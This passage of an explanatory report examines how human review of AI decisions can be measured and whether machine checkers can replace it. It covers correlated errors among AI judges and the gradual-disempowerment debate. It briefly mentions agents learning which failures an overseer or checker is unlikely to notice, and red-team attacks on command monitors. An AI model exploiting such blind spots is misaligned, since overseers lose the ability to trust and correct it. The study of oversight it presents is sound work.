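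The best-established indicator, labour's share of GDP, is only loosely connected to oversight. If the shop's 15 reviewers stopped reading files but kept their jobs, their wages would still count towards labour's share as before. The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI would be much more informative, but measuring it would require defining a major decision and establishing whether the manager who signed it had really made it.

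### What every sector could report

Four sets of figures would allow a reasonable comparison between sectors:

- the number of AI decisions, and the share that a person reviewed before they took effect;
- the catch rate and false-alarm rate on hidden planted errors, with the number planted;
- the same two rates when reviewers work without the AI;
- the median time from an error to its discovery and to its reversal, with the share that nobody reversed.

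Raw catch rates would still not be comparable across sectors, because a wrong delivery date is easier to spot than a flaw in an experiment. To adjust for this, each sector could also give the same planted errors to competent people with plenty of time. If insurance doctors normally catch 40% of the errors and unhurried doctors catch 80%, normal review catches half as many as unhurried review. If software engineers normally catch 30% and unhurried engineers catch 90%, it catches a third as many. For trading, the equivalent would be the share of planted faults that limits or staff stop before losses reach a set amount.

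Organisations have strong reasons not to publish such figures. The UK regulator, like those in the EU, does not accept a token review as human involvement, according to Binns and Gallo's *Automated Decision Making* and the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A lender that measured a catch rate of 10% would therefore create evidence that its human review was not meaningful and that it owed applicants extra legal safeguards. If someone sued, a court might order the lender to hand over the results.

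Averages can also hide where review is missing. The ICO observes that a hiring manager may carefully consider a successful candidate but reject another with a click because of a low automated score. Employers and insurers should therefore report figures for refusals separately.

Commercial secrecy also makes a loss of oversight hard to measure. Chan and colleagues rate information about AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's strategy, and figures on defects as moderately to highly sensitive. Armed forces and fraud investigators have a better reason for secrecy, since an opponent who knew which kinds of error reviewers tend to miss could exploit them.

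Some organisations would benefit from publishing their reviewers' catch rates. Uber lost its court case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show that its employees had influenced dismissals, and a good catch rate would have been useful evidence. But if only organisations with good results publish, their sector will look better than it is. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly combining the figures for a whole industry. That would protect trade secrets, but an industry average could hide one company whose reviewers catch almost nothing.

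Regulation has reduced this problem in airport security. Many countries require planted images, and under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. A regulator could similarly require every insurer to take the same planted-error test. The regulator would have to supply the cases, because an insurer that wrote its own could improve its score by making the errors easy to find.

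## Does thinner human review mean that people are losing control?

An organisation may still control its AI even if its human reviewers stop few bad decisions, because software may catch what they miss and managers may still be able to change what the AI does. People disagree about whether software can take over the checking, and about whether thin review in one sector is an early sign that people are losing influence over society as a whole.

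### The case for letting machines check

In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers refused 13.6%. Software is also easier to improve than people are. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then adjusted the check to stop the ones that had succeeded. When Apollo tried attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the adjusted check caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Training is unlikely to bring as much improvement in people who approve hundreds of requests a day.

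Making people approve everything may not help either. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's February study of agents, which warns that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". On this view, people need to be able to step in when it matters, but they don't need to approve every action. Gomes and McPeak make a similar argument for the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, warning that constant permission requests create a safety problem of their own because people stop reading them.

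Both companies benefit when customers let agents run for longer. But Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who doesn't sell agents, is at least as sceptical about human reviewers. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they give people tasks that most research suggests people can't do reliably. For example, police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States overruled their software, but often to jail defendants it had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

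Green also objects that human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. Green points out that if a score may only support a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway, there is no reason to use it. To improve sentences, the score has to change some of them, and then its errors matter. Similarly, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's precision, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that a person would review. The reviewer may then get the blame for a system that more senior people chose.

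However, Green thinks officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they would not trust without a reviewer. He doesn't conclude that governments should rely on algorithms alone. Much of his evidence concerns predictions about people, where even an expert may not know the right answer. A reviewer can more easily tell whether a command would delete a database. His findings therefore weaken the case for human review without showing that machine review works.

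### Two checks can make the same mistake

Suppose the online shop replaces its reviewers with two AI checkers, each of which misses 10% of the agent's bad decisions. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same decision only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always make the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and the shop still misses 10%. In between, if each checker misses a share p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

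p² + ρp(1 − p)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured such correlations in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by having AI models judge which of two answers was better. The table applies their results to the 58 bad decisions the shop's agent makes each day. The table is only an illustration, since checking refunds is a different task.

| Pair of checkers | Error correlation | Both miss | Bad decisions missed per day |
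|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1% | 0.6 |
| One leading model and one small open model | 0.07 | 1.6% | 0.9 |
| Two judges from a group of small open models | 0.21 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| Leading models from two different companies | 0.56 | 6.0% | 3.5 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 10% | 5.8 |

The 0.56 is the average for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using more judges doesn't fully solve the problem. The small open models' panel of ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

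The shop could combine leading models with weaker ones, whose errors overlap less. Hossain and colleagues found that this more than doubled the amount of independent evidence compared with using leading models alone. But a checker can make different errors simply because it makes more of them, and on one set of questions the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

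*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors also overlapped between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

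People are also more likely to miss a danger that the machine has missed. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. A person who reviews only what the software has passed may therefore catch a smaller share of dangerous commands than their overall rate suggests.

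Giving the second check different evidence may help more than buying it from a different company. Two AI models that read the same email from a customer may both misread the delivery date, but a simple program that compares the date with the courier's records will not. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks like this to supplement human review for anything that doesn't require judgment.

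### Who checks the checker?

An AI checker that shares an agent's errors also makes the agent look better than it is. Suppose the shop's agent gets 2% of decisions wrong and the checker makes the same mistake in half of those cases. If the checker is otherwise accurate, it will report an error rate of 1%. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model to grade others. The grading model overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. They recommend calibrating each pairing of model and grader against known correct answers.

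Checkers can also make weak evidence look strong. If ten AI judges compare two agents on 100 cases, they produce 1,000 votes, but many repeat the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of their comparisons showed a statistically significant difference when they treated every vote as separate evidence, but not when they counted each case once. A manager who overlooked this might replace an agent with one that was no better.

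Somebody therefore has to provide answers that don't come from the checkers. In one part of their study, Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose how to combine the judges' votes. At five minutes each, the shop could label 100 cases in just over eight hours, whereas reviewing all 2,880 daily decisions would take 240 hours. This difference is a strong argument for machine checking, because the shop could give those 100 cases to its best people and allow them more time.

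It would have to repeat the exercise whenever the agent, the checker or the kind of complaint changed. The people labelling the cases would also need to stay good at settling claims, which is harder if they no longer do it every day. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may learn which failures an overseer is unlikely to notice. An agent trained to satisfy a particular checker could similarly learn which failures that checker misses.

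Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the view that better-aligned AI, which more reliably does what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that developers have not shown that they can build such systems, and that a common alignment method relies on ratings from people who may themselves be tired or overly trusting. Developers are also increasingly replacing human ratings with AI feedback, which leaves people fewer chances to correct the system. Anthropic, an AI developer, still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

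### Accuracy does not settle who decides

Robodebt's software calculated debts exactly as officials intended, so even a perfect check for software errors would not have stopped it. Only someone with authority over the scheme could decide that the government should not calculate debts that way.

The same is true of less dramatic choices. The shop's checker can confirm that a refund claim arrived four days late, but somebody has to decide whether a customer who was in hospital should get the money anyway. A more accurate model might predict what the manager would decide, but that wouldn't give it the right to decide or give the customer anyone to hold responsible.

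Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The agency would publish this explanation and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the explanation and a democratic process had approved it. This would give people a say while they can still reject the whole system. But the approval could become outdated as the algorithm or its use changed, so someone would have to keep checking whether the original reasons still held. Private companies would need a different process because the public doesn't elect their managers.

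Machine checking can make up for much of the lost human review of routine decisions if errors are easy to define and people regularly test the checker on new cases. It can't replace the people who set the rules and have the power to change them. For example, people still have to decide what should trigger an automatic pause in trading.

### How could people lose influence over society?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose this power even if no AI system tries to take it. They start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People influence companies and governments openly by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes, for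 example, needs its citizens less and so has less reason to listen to them.

Competition rewards organisations for replacing people. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI act faster and more cheaply, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Employers who expect AI to take over a job also have less reason to train people for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people can make AI more necessary.

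Losses in the economy, culture and the state could then reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich by using AI could spend the money lobbying for weaker rules. AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could influence what people want from their government. The government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income to protect people who had lost their jobs. But people would then depend for money on a state that no longer relied on their work or taxes.

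Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to secure even basic necessities. In a milder version, people would grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produced. Ordinary measures of prosperity might not show the change.

Thinner review in customer service or software engineering is at most an example of the second step. It shows that organisations will stop checking decisions when checking is expensive, but not that they no longer need people or that governments no longer listen to people.

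### Would owners and voters stay in charge?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people can stop working without losing economic power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies, land and other assets, and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. As consumers, people would still influence what AI systems produced, including entertainment and news.

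Davidson expects such changes to disempower many people because ownership is unequal. But if AI does what its users intend, Davidson finds it hard to see how the heads of leading governments and AI companies would lose power too. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers for warnings, and they are few enough to coordinate with each other. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

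This objection is strongest against the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It is much less reassuring for people who own little and don't run a government. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments or public payments has nothing else to fall back on. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that redistribution by the state protects people only as long as the state continues to serve them.

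Formal power can also become ceremonial. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although the King has no say in how much people pay. Yet this example partly supports Davidson, because English kings noticed that they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that leading English politicians had invited. People who hold formal power may resist losing it if they recognise in time what is happening.

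Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. If a city's AI planner built the homes and parks residents wanted, the residents might have more influence over their surroundings than before, even though they made fewer decisions. This is a good reason not to treat the number of decisions people make as a measure of their control. But residents would still need a way to find out whether the planner was serving them, and to replace it if it wasn't.

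Finally, Davidson thinks society can deal with gradual problems as they appear, with better evidence than it has today and with help from AI. That requires people to notice the problems early. Robodebt ran for more than four years even though it had obvious victims, and slower changes without obvious victims could take longer to recognise.

A commenter on the online version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper asks for more concrete scenarios and evidence, and Davidson asks which harmful activities competition would reward, and how strongly. Without these details, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis.

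### When does a loss in one sector predict others?

An early loss of oversight in one sector is a useful warning only if its causes exist in other sectors. One reason for the loss in customer service is that mistakes are easy to correct, which isn't true in air defense. But if companies stop reading refund decisions because competitors would otherwise undercut them, insurers under similar pressure might stop reading claims decisions.

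Several organisations can also jointly cause harm that none of them would notice alone. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used AI models to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and the paper cites theoretical work suggesting that applicants could benefit on average when employers use the same model. Still, a recruiter who carefully reviewed one company's rejections would not see that the other 19 had rejected the same person.

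### Telling delegation from loss of control

One way to tell harmless delegation from a loss of control is to ask whether an organisation can still change course without serious damage to itself. In a summary of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to overrule its AI's advice and sees the share price collapse. The directors can still legally choose another strategy, but the financial damage would be too great for them to do so.

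To give every decision a five-minute check again, the online shop would have to hire 15 more reviewers. At $24 an hour for an eight-hour day, they would cost $2,880 a day, or one dollar per decision. The shop could afford this if it made a profit of $20,000 a day. If competition had reduced its profit to $2,000, its manager would have the same formal authority to restore the checks, but doing so would put the shop out of business unless it raised prices or its competitors did the same.

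People can depend on a technology without losing control of it, though. Whether they can redirect it matters more than whether they can do without it. A hospital can't work without electricity, but the power company doesn't decide which patients the hospital treats. The shop might likewise need AI but still be able to change its refund policy, test whether the agent follows it and switch to another supplier.

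| What to observe | Harmless delegation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Managers change the AI's goals or limits | Its decisions change as they intended | They can't tell what changed, or can't afford the result |
| Staff disagree with the AI | They can investigate using other evidence | They can only ask the same AI, or one with similar errors |
| The organisation wants to replace the system | It can do so in a reasonable time | Nobody else can do the work |
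| Customers, workers or citizens object | They can get a bad decision or rule changed | Nobody they can reach has the power to change it |
| An organisation keeps more human review | It can stay in business | Competitors drive it out |

Organisations could test most of this directly. The shop could tell its agent to accept claims up to a week late, then check a sample of decisions against the new rule and record how long the change took and what it cost. If it repeated the test every year and the same change became slower and more expensive each time, the shop would be losing control even if the agent made fewer mistakes. If changes stayed cheap and worked as intended, people reading fewer decisions would be much less worrying.
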